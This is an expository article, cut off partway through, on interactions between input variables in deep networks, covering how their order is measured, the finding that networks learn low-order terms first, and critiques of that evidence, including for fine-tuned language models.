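# Low-order interactions and simplicity bias in deep networks: why simple terms are learned first and what they reveal about a model

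## Interactions between inputs and how their order is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or a next word, by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what the layers compute. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its error, called the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Researchers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a complete network that they can test, and comparing checkpoints shows what the network learned early and what it learned late.

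Much of what a network learns involves several parts of the input together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. Without "never", the sentence is a complaint. Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although neither word is praise and the positive effect comes from the pair. An interaction is an effect that a set of input parts has jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute, and its order is the number of parts in the set. A single part acting alone counts as order one.

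Several groups of researchers have found that deep networks learn low-order effects before high-order ones. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes and described two phases of training. Middle- and high-order effects left over from the random starting parameters fade first, and then the order of the learned effects rises. Zhang, Ren and Lou (August 2026) restated the finding in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, reporting that after 8 epochs of training, an image classifier's interactions were mainly of orders one and two. Both papers come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has written more than 30 papers on these interactions and whose definitions are used in much of the literature.

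The pattern is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions or to learn them first. Another form is spectral bias, in which a network fits the low-frequency parts of its target function, which vary slowly and smoothly, faster than the high-frequency parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named this effect in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) describes it more generally by splitting the remaining error into a ranked family of component functions, where the error in the low-frequency components decays first. A third form, distributional simplicity bias, is the tendency of a network to use simple statistics of its training set, such as averages and pairwise correlations, before complex ones. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to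 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*.

How these biases relate is an open question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that neither spectral bias nor distributional simplicity bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other, since spectral bias concerns the learned function and distributional simplicity bias concerns the data. They also raise the possibility that networks simply favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that patterns of low order and low spectral frequency happen to be the common ones, either in nature or because of how people collect data. Testing any such idea requires a numerical definition of simplicity, and the definitions in use differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

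### Input variables, masking and the baseline value

An interaction describes how the output changes when parts of the input are missing. To measure one, a researcher has to define "part" and "missing."

Input variables are the parts of an input, such as words or image patches, that one can keep or remove. Removing a variable is called masking. Most networks need an input of fixed shape, so masking replaces the variable with a fixed baseline value. Let N be the set of all n variables and T a subset of N. Then x_T is the input in which the variables in T keep their original values and all others take their baseline values, and v(x_T) is the network's output on that input. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked versions, including the intact input and the fully masked one.

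The order of an interaction depends on what counts as one input variable. In 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into an 8 by 8 grid and drew ten patches from the central region. Zhang and colleagues treat words or whole phrases of a prompt as variables, and in their image experiments the patches outside the chosen ten stay visible. An interaction of order three among such patches may involve thousands of pixels. A three-word idiom gives an effect of order three if each word is a variable, but of order one if the whole phrase is.

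Baseline values differ by type of data. In their 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues set an image patch to zero in the grid of intermediate values that an early layer computes. For sentences, they substituted the placeholder token that the language model BERT already uses for hidden words. For three-dimensional shapes, which the network receives as clouds of points, they moved all the points in a cluster to its centre. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) called the definition of an optimal baseline an open problem. They chose to learn the values, starting from each variable's average and adjusting it slightly towards the value that made the list of interactions shortest.

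The same network and input can have interactions of different orders depending on the baseline, the value that replaces a masked input. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers and receives 3 and 3. With a baseline of 0, the output is 9 when both numbers are present and 0 otherwise, so the whole effect has order two. With a baseline of 1, the output is 1 when both numbers are masked, 3 when either is present alone, and 9 when both are present. Each number then has an effect of 2 by itself, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 4.

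The output must also be a single number. For classifiers, the Shanghai group uses the log odds of the correct category, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network gives it. This choice also affects the measured interactions, because an interaction is a departure from addition, and effects that add up on one scale may not add up on another. For example, if two cues each raise the log odds by 2 from even odds, and together raise them by 4, they have no interaction in log odds. In probability, each cue alone raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88 and both together raise it to 0.98, an interaction of about −0.28.

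### The AND interaction, worked by hand

The AND interaction of a set S is the effect on the output that appears only when every variable in S is present. Its formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S, which is also the order of the interaction. The formula adds the output for S itself, subtracts the outputs for every subset with one variable fewer, adds back those with two fewer, and so on down to the empty set. Game theorists know the quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, a measure of what a coalition of players earns beyond what its smaller coalitions earn. Mathematicians call it a Möbius coefficient.

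The 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues uses the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down". Suppose a network scores how calming a text is and, with these three words as the variables, gives the outputs below. The numbers are invented.

| Words present | Output | AND interaction of exactly that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| take | 2 | 1 |
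| it | 1 | 0 |
| easy | 3 | 2 |
| take, it | 2 | 0 |
| take, easy | 3 | −1 |
| it, easy | 3 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 7 | 4 |

For a single word, the formula gives the change from the fully masked input, which for "take" is 2 − 1 = 1. For the pair "take" and "easy", it gives 3 − 2 − 3 + 1 = −1. The two words raise the output by 1 and 2 separately but by only 2 together, so the pair's term subtracts the overlap. For all three words, the formula gives 7 − 2 − 3 − 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. This equals the change in the joint effect of "take" and "easy" when "it" is added, from −1 to 7 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 3.

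For any selection of words left unmasked, the model's output equals the sum of the interactions of all sets inside that selection. The sum is 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3 for "take" and "easy", 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3 for "it" and "easy", 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for "take" and "it", and 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 4 = 7 for all three words. These sums match the outputs in the table.

This always works. The sum of I(S) over every S inside a selection U includes the output of a smaller selection T once for each S that contains T and fits inside U, with a sign that depends on the size of S. For any variable in U but not in T, these sets form pairs that differ only in that variable. The two sets in each pair have opposite signs, so the output of T cancels, and only the output of U remains.

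The identity holds for any function, including a trained model, an untrained one, or a table of random numbers. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out the two-variable case with arbitrary outputs α, β, γ and δ for the empty set, each single variable and the pair, and the pair's term is always δ − β − γ + α. The 2ⁿ interactions are another way of writing the 2ⁿ outputs. The Shanghai group calls the identity universal matching and gives it a large role in its argument that interactions explain a network, but the identity alone is not enough to show this. Empirical evidence comes from the sizes of the terms, including how many are large, at which orders, and at which point in training.

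The Shapley value, a standard score for the importance of one input variable, is the sum of all AND interactions that include the variable, with each interaction divided equally among its members. In the example, "take" gets 1 − 1/2 + 4/3, about 1.83, "it" gets 4/3 and "easy" gets about 2.83. The three scores add up to 6, the full rise in output from 1 to 7. They do not show that "it" has an effect only in combination with other words, and they cannot be used to measure the order of the interactions.

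### OR interactions and the sparsest split

Some effects appear as soon as any one of several cues is present. In an example from Ren and colleagues (2024), a network recognises a spotted coat from either of two speckled regions of a dog picture, and the second region adds nothing once the first is visible. An OR interaction is an effect of this sort: it appears when at least one variable in the set is present. The formula mirrors the one above, except that it starts from the intact input and masks the members of S:

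I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T means all the variables except those in T. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) spells out the symmetry. If one swaps the roles of the true values and the baseline values, so that the blank input counts as the real one, an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction, up to its sign.

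AND terms alone can represent any function of which variables are present, so OR terms only shorten the description. For example, a function that outputs 1 if at least one of three variables is present and 0 otherwise can be written in AND terms as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if its variable is present and 0 if not. A single OR term of order three replaces these seven terms, which range from order one to order three.

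When both AND and OR terms are allowed, the decomposition is no longer unique. Ren and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, split every masked output into an AND part, equal to half the output plus an adjustable number γ_T, and an OR part, equal to half the output minus the same number. They compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second, then tune all the γ_T to minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions. This tends to push many terms to zero, with the aim of finding the sparsest description. They also let each output move by up to 2% of the difference between the outputs for the intact and fully masked inputs, because small noise in the outputs can produce large spurious terms at high order. The 2026 formulation by Zhang and colleagues includes a tolerance of similar size, so its reconstruction is close but not exact.

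The split between AND and OR terms affects any statement about order. In the three-variable example, the AND description puts more total strength at orders one and two than at order three, while the OR description puts all of it at order three. When a paper reports that a network's interactions are few and mostly of low order, the list is short partly because an optimiser was used to find a short one, and the distribution over orders depends on which short list it found.

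The Shanghai group plots interaction strength against order using only salient interactions, those whose size exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 3% of the average gap between the intact and the fully masked output in the 2024 experiments, and 2% in the 2026 paper. For each order, the researchers add up the absolute sizes of the salient interactions, average over inputs, and divide by the mean across orders. The division removes the general growth of outputs during training and leaves only the relative weight of each order. It doesn't correct for the number of possible sets at each order. Ten variables form 10 sets of size one, 45 of size two, 252 of size five and one of size ten, so a middle order can dominate the curve because it has many interactions of modest size.

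### The cost of measuring everything

Computing all the interactions among n input variables requires running the network on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, which took 35 to 40 seconds per input in the 2024 experiments. Twenty variables require about a million runs, and twenty-five about 34 million. Zhang and colleagues began with a grid of 25 image patches, which was too many, so they merged neighbouring patches until 13 variables remained. This rapid growth in the number of runs explains why so many findings about order use ten or so units per input, picked by hand or drawn at random.

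Functions with few non-zero terms, all of low order, can be recovered from fewer masked inputs. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives a method that recovers K non-zero AND terms from a number of masked inputs proportional to K times n, under certain assumptions. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) choose each masked input based on earlier results. The number they need grows only with the number of non-zero terms, the highest order among them and the logarithm of n. Their guarantee is for exact outputs. Kang and colleagues report that the 2024 method fails on real networks because AND terms overlap, which amplifies noise.

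Their own method, SPEX, avoids the problem by searching for a different kind of term. It handles inputs of about 1,000 variables, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, using tens of thousands of masked inputs. One setting approximately limits how many variables a term may involve. They set it to 5 in their experiments because most of the terms they found were smaller. A search with this limit is practical for explaining an output, but it cannot show that larger terms are absent.

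### Fourier terms, and why "simple" depends on the basis

SPEX searches for Fourier terms. A network's outputs on masked inputs define a function f of n on/off variables, where 1 means present and 0 means masked. The Fourier term of a set S, written χ_S, equals +1 when an even number of the variables in S are on and −1 when an odd number are. Any function of on/off variables is a weighted sum of these terms, just as it is a weighted sum of AND terms, and the weight of χ_S is the average of f times χ_S over all 2ⁿ ways of masking the inputs. The number of variables in S is the degree of the term. Degree is somewhat like frequency, because a high-degree term changes sign when any one of many variables changes.

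AND terms use the blank input as their reference point, while Fourier terms average over all contexts. The AND interaction of "take" alone compares an input containing only that word with the blank input. The Fourier weight of "take" alone is −1/2 times the average change the word makes across every combination of the other words. The product of two distinct Fourier terms also averages to zero. This property, called orthogonality, allows each weight to be estimated separately.

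Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give exact formulas for passing between the two descriptions. Writing F(S) for the Fourier weight of S,

F(S) = (−1)^|S| · Σ I(K) / 2^|K|, summed over all sets K that contain S,

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(K), summed over the same sets.

Each AND term therefore contributes to the Fourier weights of all its subsets, and each Fourier term contributes to the AND terms of all its subsets. The largest set with a non-zero term has the same size in both descriptions. The terms for smaller sets can be entirely different, as three small functions show.

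| Output is 1 when | AND terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| all three inputs are on (AND) | one term, of order three | eight terms, each of size 1/8 |
| at least one input is on (OR) | seven terms, each of size 1 | a constant of 7/8 and seven terms of size 1/8 |
| an odd number of inputs are on (parity) | seven terms, of sizes 1, 2 and 4 | a constant of 1/2 and one term of size 1/2 |

The three-way AND is a single third-order term when measured by order, but its Fourier expansion uses all eight possible terms. Erginbas and colleagues note that, in general, an AND of d inputs has all 2^d Fourier terms. The function is still mostly simple when measured by degree, because six sevenths of its variation around the average lies in terms of degree one and two. A network that learned only those terms would already have most of the function.

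Parity reverses the picture. It reports whether the number of active inputs is odd, and in Fourier terms it is a constant plus a single term of degree three. In AND terms it is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

For a parity function, the AND terms sum to 1 with one input on, 2 − 2 = 0 with two on, and 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 with three on. The coefficients double in size and alternate in sign with each order, so the tenth-order term in a parity of ten inputs has a coefficient of −512, although the output is always 0 or 1.

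In that expression, each input has a first-order AND interaction of 1, the largest possible for a single input when outputs are 0 or 1. But when the three inputs are independent and each is on half the time, no single input or pair of inputs helps predict parity. The AND term is non-zero because switching on one input changes the output when the others are off. The same switch changes the output the opposite way in other contexts, which is why the first-order Fourier weight is zero. A low-order AND term therefore may not predict the answer by itself, and an account of training that relies on individually predictive cues has to work with degree.

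Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does. They describe their method as projecting the network's own patterns, whatever those are, onto the space of interactions.

### Five quantities that papers call order

In the work on AND and OR interactions, order is the number of inputs in the set S. Writers who use Fourier terms usually call a similar count degree, though the two differ below the top level, as described above.

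Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, use "order" to mean context size, the number of other variables present when measuring the joint effect of a pair. In the worked example, the pair "take" and "easy" has a joint effect of −1 when "it" is absent and 3 when "it" is present. The set has two members in both cases, but the context size rises from zero to one. A strong pair effect in a large context can come from AND terms of two or more variables. Their finding that networks represent middle orders weakly is about context size, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a finding about sets of middle size.

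The remaining meanings of "order" describe data rather than a network. A statistical moment is the average of a product of variables over a data set, and its order is the number of factors in that product. A mean has order one, a covariance order two, and co-skewness order three. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which networks learned differences between category averages first, then covariances, and only later the higher-order moments.

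Rende and colleagues write the probability of a sentence in terms of couplings between its tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. The order, or degree, of a coupling is the number of tokens it ties together. This differs from the order of a moment, because a distribution with only pairwise couplings can still show correlations among four tokens when the pairs link into chains.

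Three-bit parity shows how the five measures differ. Suppose each example in a data set has three independent, balanced bits and a label equal to their parity. A network computes the label perfectly, and the baseline value of each bit is "off".

| Quantity | What it counts | Value for three-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Order (set size) | variables in one AND or OR interaction | AND terms at orders 1, 2 and 3 |
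| Degree | variables in one Fourier term | 3, apart from the constant |
| Context size | other variables present when one measures a pair | a pair effect of −2 at size 0 and +2 at size 1 |
| Order of a statistical moment | distinct variables multiplied in an average over the data | no dependence below 4 (three bits and the label) |
| Order of a data distribution | units that one coupling ties together | 4 |

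No weighted sum of the task's lower-order terms, those of orders one and two, correlates with the label, although their presence makes the task look partly easy when judged by set size alone.

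## What happens to interactions of each order during training

The main evidence that networks learn low-order interactions first is a set of curves that plot interaction strength against order at each checkpoint. Zhang, Lin and colleagues first described a two-phase pattern in these curves in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024). Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements later that year and added a mathematical theory of the pattern.

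### The 2024 experiments

The networks in both studies were small by current standards. The researchers trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), CUB-200-2011 (birds) and Tiny-ImageNet (a wide range of objects). Two language models, BERT-Tiny and BERT-Medium, learned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. DGCNN learned to classify three-dimensional shapes from clouds of points. Ren and colleagues trained nine combinations of network and data set, using 512 epochs for DGCNN and 256 for the rest.

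Interactions were measured on 50 randomly chosen test inputs, each with ten input variables. The curves show the relative strength, at each checkpoint, of only those interactions above the 3% salience threshold.

Ren and colleagues also gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 5% of those in CUB-200-2011, to make overfitting easier to see. Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something particular to that image, so the random labels probably exaggerate the late part of the pattern in these three data sets. They cannot be its only cause, because the same pattern appeared for Tiny-ImageNet, the film reviews and the point clouds, whose labels the researchers did not change.

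### The two phases

Before training, the curve is spindle-shaped, highest at the middle orders and low at both ends. Random parameters produce small, random interactions in sets of every size, and the curve peaks in the middle largely because the middle orders contain the most sets.

In the first phase, the strength at middle and high orders shrinks towards zero while the strength at low orders grows. By the end, most of the networks have almost only low-order interactions. In the second phase, strength spreads back to higher orders, first to slightly higher ones and later to much higher ones. Some of the networks in the first 2024 study finished training with many interactions of middle and high order. The length of the phases varies somewhat between architectures.

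An interaction that fades in the first phase can come back in the second. Ren and colleagues consider this consistent with their account because they think the early version came from the random parameters, while the network learned the later version from the data.

Both studies connect the phases to the loss gap, the difference between a network's loss on test data and its loss on training data. The gap stays small throughout the first phase and widens quickly soon after the second phase begins. Part of this agreement follows from the definition Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, which ended the first phase at the epoch when the gap began to grow. The definition did not guarantee that the interactions would also change near that epoch, but most of the networks had lost their high-order interactions just before it, and the order of their interactions rose just after it.

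The spindle at the start of training depends on random initial parameters. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found no initial spindle for BERT-Medium, whose interactions were of very low order from the beginning. They suggest that the model had already learned low-order interactions during pretraining on a large body of text. Higher-order interactions still appeared later in training. The first phase therefore seems to be a network's recovery from a random start, while the later rise in order does not require one.

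### How the method affects the curves

The threshold for salience is a fraction of the network's own output change, which is small before training and grows as the network becomes more confident. Suppose the average output change rises from 0.2 at the start to 10 later on, which raises the threshold from 0.006 to 0.3. An interaction with a constant size of 0.05 would count as salient at the start and drop out of the curve later. Some of the fading in the first phase could come from this rise in the threshold.

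The rescaling makes the second phase ambiguous in a similar way. If low orders have a total strength of 8 and high orders a total of 2, the high orders make up 20%. If the low-order strength then falls to 4 and nothing else changes, the high-order share rises to 33%, which looks the same on a rescaled curve as growth at high orders. A plot of absolute strength next to the relative one would show which happened.

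The choice of variables lowers the measured order. The image patches outside the chosen ten always stay visible, so an effect that needs six patches counts as order one if only one of them is among the ten. More exactly, the measured interaction of a set S is the sum of the full interactions of every set made up of S and any number of the always-visible patches. This bias is present at every checkpoint, so it does not easily explain why the curves change during training, but it means that "mainly orders one and two" describes the ten patches and not the whole image. The patches are also regions of an early layer's output, which changes during training, so the variables are not quite the same from one checkpoint to the next.

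Ren and colleagues give no error bars, explaining that their experiments were meant only to reproduce a known phenomenon and test their theory. They used 50 inputs and ten randomly chosen variables in each, so the broad change from a spindle to low orders and back is probably reliable, but small differences between neighbouring orders may not be.

Nearly all of these measurements also come from Quanshi Zhang's group, which uses similar settings each time. The group's other papers on training include *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues) and *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025). Because the papers share a method, they would tend to agree even if it were flawed. Independent support for the idea that networks learn simple effects first has to come from other methods, such as altering the training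 data.

### Whether low-order interactions generalise better

The group's interpretation of the two phases rests on an earlier claim, that low-order interactions generalise better than high-order ones. An interaction generalises if it appears in new data as well as in the training data. Huilin Zhou and colleagues, in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), turned this idea into a number for each order. For every set of k variables, they averaged the interaction over the training examples of one category, and then did the same over the test examples. They compared the two lists of averages using the Jaccard similarity,

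Sim = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where the a's are the sizes of the average effects in the training data, the b's are the sizes in the test data, and positive and negative effects have separate entries. The similarity is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose an order has three sets, with average effects of 2, −1 and 0.5 in training and 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 in testing. The first two sets overlap by 1.5 and 0.5. The third has no overlap, because its effect changes sign. The numerator is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the denominator is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and the similarity is 0.5.

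Zhou and colleagues found that low orders usually had a higher similarity than high orders. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one network on each of their four image data sets, averaging over the first ten categories, and the similarity kept falling as the order rose. Cheng and colleagues found the same trend, and both teams present it as curves without stating a value for each order. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) use the same measure and also report weaker generalisation at high orders.

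The trend has at least two possible explanations. High-order interactions may reflect quirks of the training examples, as the group believes, or they may be harder to measure. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ network outputs, so small fluctuations in those outputs can add up. Suppose a set has a true average effect of 1 in both the training and the test data. If the measured averages are 1.1 and 0.9, the similarity is 0.82. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, it is 0.33, even though the interaction generalises perfectly. Comparing the average effects measured on two random halves of the training data could distinguish these explanations. If the halves differ from each other as much as the training data differ from the test data, the high-order effects are unstable rather than specific to the training examples.

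The similarity also describes a whole order at once, so it doesn't show whether any single interaction generalises. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, proposed a test for individual interactions. They train a second network on the test set and give both networks the same input. An interaction from the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second network and pushes the output in the same direction. This avoids searching many test examples for the same combination of words or patches, which would be very slow for text.

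The test assumes that the second network has learned the patterns in the test set, and its result depends on how many interactions are salient at each order. With ten variables, there are ten sets of order one. If seven of these are salient in the second network, a randomly chosen interaction has a 70% chance of being salient there and about a 35% chance of matching in sign as well. At order five there are 252 sets. If ten of these are salient, the chance of matching in both salience and sign is about 2%. Low orders would therefore score better even if the two networks had nothing in common. A fair comparison between orders has to subtract the matches expected by chance.

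In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training examples (about 100 of MNIST's 60,000 images) and compared 100 of the mislabelled examples with 100 ordinary ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled examples. This makes sense because a 3 labelled "7" looks like every other 3, so the network needs a detailed combination of features to single it out. The experiment is good evidence that memorising produces high-order interactions, but it doesn't show that high-order interactions usually come from memorising, since some real categories may also depend on many features together.

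### Three phases, and test accuracy in the second

The first 2024 study describes the second phase as the start of overfitting but also reports that test accuracy keeps rising during it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time. Ren and colleagues give the same explanation and add that the useful features lower both training and test loss, while the overfitted ones widen the gap between the two.

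The gap between training and test loss can grow while a network is still improving. Suppose the training loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while the test loss falls from 0.55 to 0.35. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25 because the loss falls more on the training examples, but the network still does better on new data than before.

He et al. deal with this by dividing the later part of training in two. Their three phases correspond to the original two as follows.

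| Stage of training | Interactions | Loss | Two-phase account | Three-phase account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | many non-generalisable ones disappear; a few simple, generalisable ones appear | training and test loss fall together | phase 1 | phase 1 |
| Middle | new ones are more complex and generalise less well | test loss still falls but levels off | phase 2 | phase 2 |
| Late | new ones are mostly complex, and few generalise | the gap keeps widening, and test loss may rise | phase 2 | phase 3 |

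The three-phase version fits the test results better because it separates the period when more complex interactions still help from the period when they mostly do not. He et al. also claim that learning non-generalisable interactions directly causes the loss gap. Their evidence is that the number of interactions and how well they generalise on average both change along with the gap. To show causation, an experiment would have to remove the non-generalisable interactions, or prevent the network from learning them, and check that the gap closes.

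Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the order of interactions for each training example and treating a rise at high orders as a sign of overfitting, which could be used to drop examples or stop training early. But if test accuracy is still rising in the second phase, stopping as soon as the order rises would leave the network less accurate than it could have been. The order of an interaction is at best a rough indicator of overfitting, and a check on held-out data is still needed to find the point where more complex interactions stop helping.

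### The decay and spindle hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues proposed that the strength of generalisable interactions is greatest at the lowest orders and decays as the order rises, while the strength of non-generalisable interactions forms a spindle, with most of it at the middle orders. The curve for a real network would then be the sum of the two.

They tested this in three ways. First, they compared each network at the end of the first phase with the same network later in training, and plotted how much the interactions of each order had changed. The plot was shaped like a spindle. Second, they added random noise to the parameters of well-trained networks. Third, they instead made small changes to the input, chosen to disturb the output. The second and third tests also produced spindles, which grew as the disturbance became stronger.

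To separate the spindle from the decaying part in a given network, Cheng and colleagues fit a formula for each. The formula for the spindle is an overall size β times a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose m variables out of αn. The factor α is included because not all n variables interact in a trained network. With ten variables and α = 0.8, for example, the spindle peaks at order four, where there are 70 ways to choose four variables out of eight. The formula for the decaying part comes from the theory of Ren and colleagues, which predicts how noise weakens the interactions of a fully trained network, most of all at high orders. It has two parameters, the amount of noise and the overall size. Cheng and colleagues choose the four parameters to match the measured curve as closely as possible, and report that little is left unexplained. During training, the spindle fades, the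 decaying part grows, and then the spindle returns as the network overfits.

The evidence for the spindle half of the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Adding noise to a network shows the effect of noise, and Cheng and colleagues have to assume that memorised patterns have the same effect. They argue that a pattern learned for a few unusual examples has no use on other inputs and acts there like random disturbance. This is plausible, but the noise experiments do not test it. Any change that affects all sets about equally will also form a spindle, whether it is useful or not, because the middle orders contain the most sets. In their comparisons across training, they also divide all strengths by the strength at order one, so a drop at order one would raise the rest of the curve.

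A more direct test is to sort the interactions by whether they generalise and then look at their orders. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in their August 2026 paper, splitting the strength at each order into a part that the network shares with a second model and a part that only the first network has. Low-order interactions were much more often shared and dominated early in training, while the networks learned middle- and high-order interactions mainly during overfitting. Positive interactions, which raise the score of the correct answer, were also more often shared than negative ones. These results support the decay half of the hypothesis, although comparing with a second model favours low orders for the reasons given above.

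Cheng and colleagues say that the hypothesis describes a general trend, so a particular low-order interaction may fail to generalise and a particular middle-order one may generalise well.

### Fine-tuning large language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of an already trained language model on prompts paired with good responses. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions during this process in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than the networks studied in 2024. They trained four Qwen and Llama models to label Reddit comments with emotions, two Qwen models to answer legal questions, and a Gemma model to follow general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The input variables were words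 from the prompt, and the output was the model's confidence in the first token of the correct response.

At each checkpoint, the researchers sorted the interactions into three groups. Removed interactions were salient before fine-tuning and no longer are. Preserved interactions have been salient at every checkpoint so far. Newly emerged interactions are all the others that are salient now. For each group, they calculated the percentage of the strength that also appears, with the same sign, in a second fine-tuned model, and the percentage left after positive and negative effects cancel out.

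Most of the removal happened within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and both of their percentages were close to zero. The preserved interactions were few and mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength also appeared in the second model. Only a few new interactions emerged in this early stage, and they scored fairly well. Many more emerged later, but these were mostly high-order and largely cancelled out, and the loss gap grew as they appeared.

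The researchers also predicted the correct token from one group of interactions at a time. Predictions from the preserved interactions, or from those that emerged early, had a lower test loss than predictions from the removed or late ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and strengthens interactions the model already had, and adds few reliable new ones.

The pattern resembles the two phases reported in 2024, but it partly results from how the groups are defined. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every checkpoint, which favours large and stable interactions. A weak interaction that was present from the start counts as newly emerged if it dips below the threshold once and then returns. The difference between preserved and newly emerged interactions is therefore partly a difference in strength.

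Cancellation is also an uncertain sign of noise, because by this measure a network that had learned parity perfectly would appear to contain mostly noise. For the parity of three inputs, the AND terms add up to 1 while their absolute sizes add up to 13, so only about 8% of the strength is left after cancellation.

Here, unlike in the earlier studies, an interaction is "generalisable" if another model fine-tuned on the same data also has it. Two models can share an interaction because it reflects something true about language, or because both learned the same quirk of the training set. For the legal questions, the two models were a smaller and a larger Qwen2.5, which probably share much of their earlier training. The researchers fine-tuned only one model on the general instructions, so they had no second model to compare it with.

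Zhang and colleagues argue that the short useful stage casts doubt on the value of very large fine-tuning data sets. The emotion data set has about 58,000 comments, and each training step used 64, so one pass takes at most about 900 steps. The useful stage lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly one pass. The runs continued for 30 passes, and the high-order interactions built up while the models saw the same comments repeatedly. This is a reason to avoid many repetitions of the same data, but testing whether more data helps would require new examples after the first pass.

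BERT-Medium, which was pretrained on a large body of text, began with interactions of very low order. Puzzlingly, the larger language models had far more pretraining but began fine-tuning with many high-order interactions, which then disappeared. The difference may come from the output that the researchers measured. Before fine-tuning, a chat model may be unlikely to begin its response with the exact token labeled correct in the data set. Its confidence in that token could then vary almost at random as words are masked, which would produce high-order interactions that have little to do with how well the model understands the prompt.

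## Tests on simplified copies of the training data

Researchers can also find out what a network has learned without masking its inputs. They build artificial images or texts that keep only some simple statistics of the real data, such as the average brightness of each pixel, and test the network on them at successive checkpoints. If the network does as well on this copy as on the real data, it is probably not yet using much that the copy lacks. None of these experiments comes from Quanshi Zhang's group, so they are a check on its findings. They aren't all independent of each other, because Sebastian Goldt in Trieste co-authored four of the papers described below.

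### From simple functions to simple data

The first experiments of this kind simplified the classifier and left the data alone. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, a paper that later work often cites under the name of its co-author Kalimeris, trained networks on two-way choices, such as whether a small photograph shows an animal or an object. They measured how much of each network's success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The measure is

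μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where Y is the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The first term is the mutual information between F and Y, or how much the network's answer reduces uncertainty about the label. The second is how much it still reduces that uncertainty for someone who already has the linear classifier's answer. If the second term is zero, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

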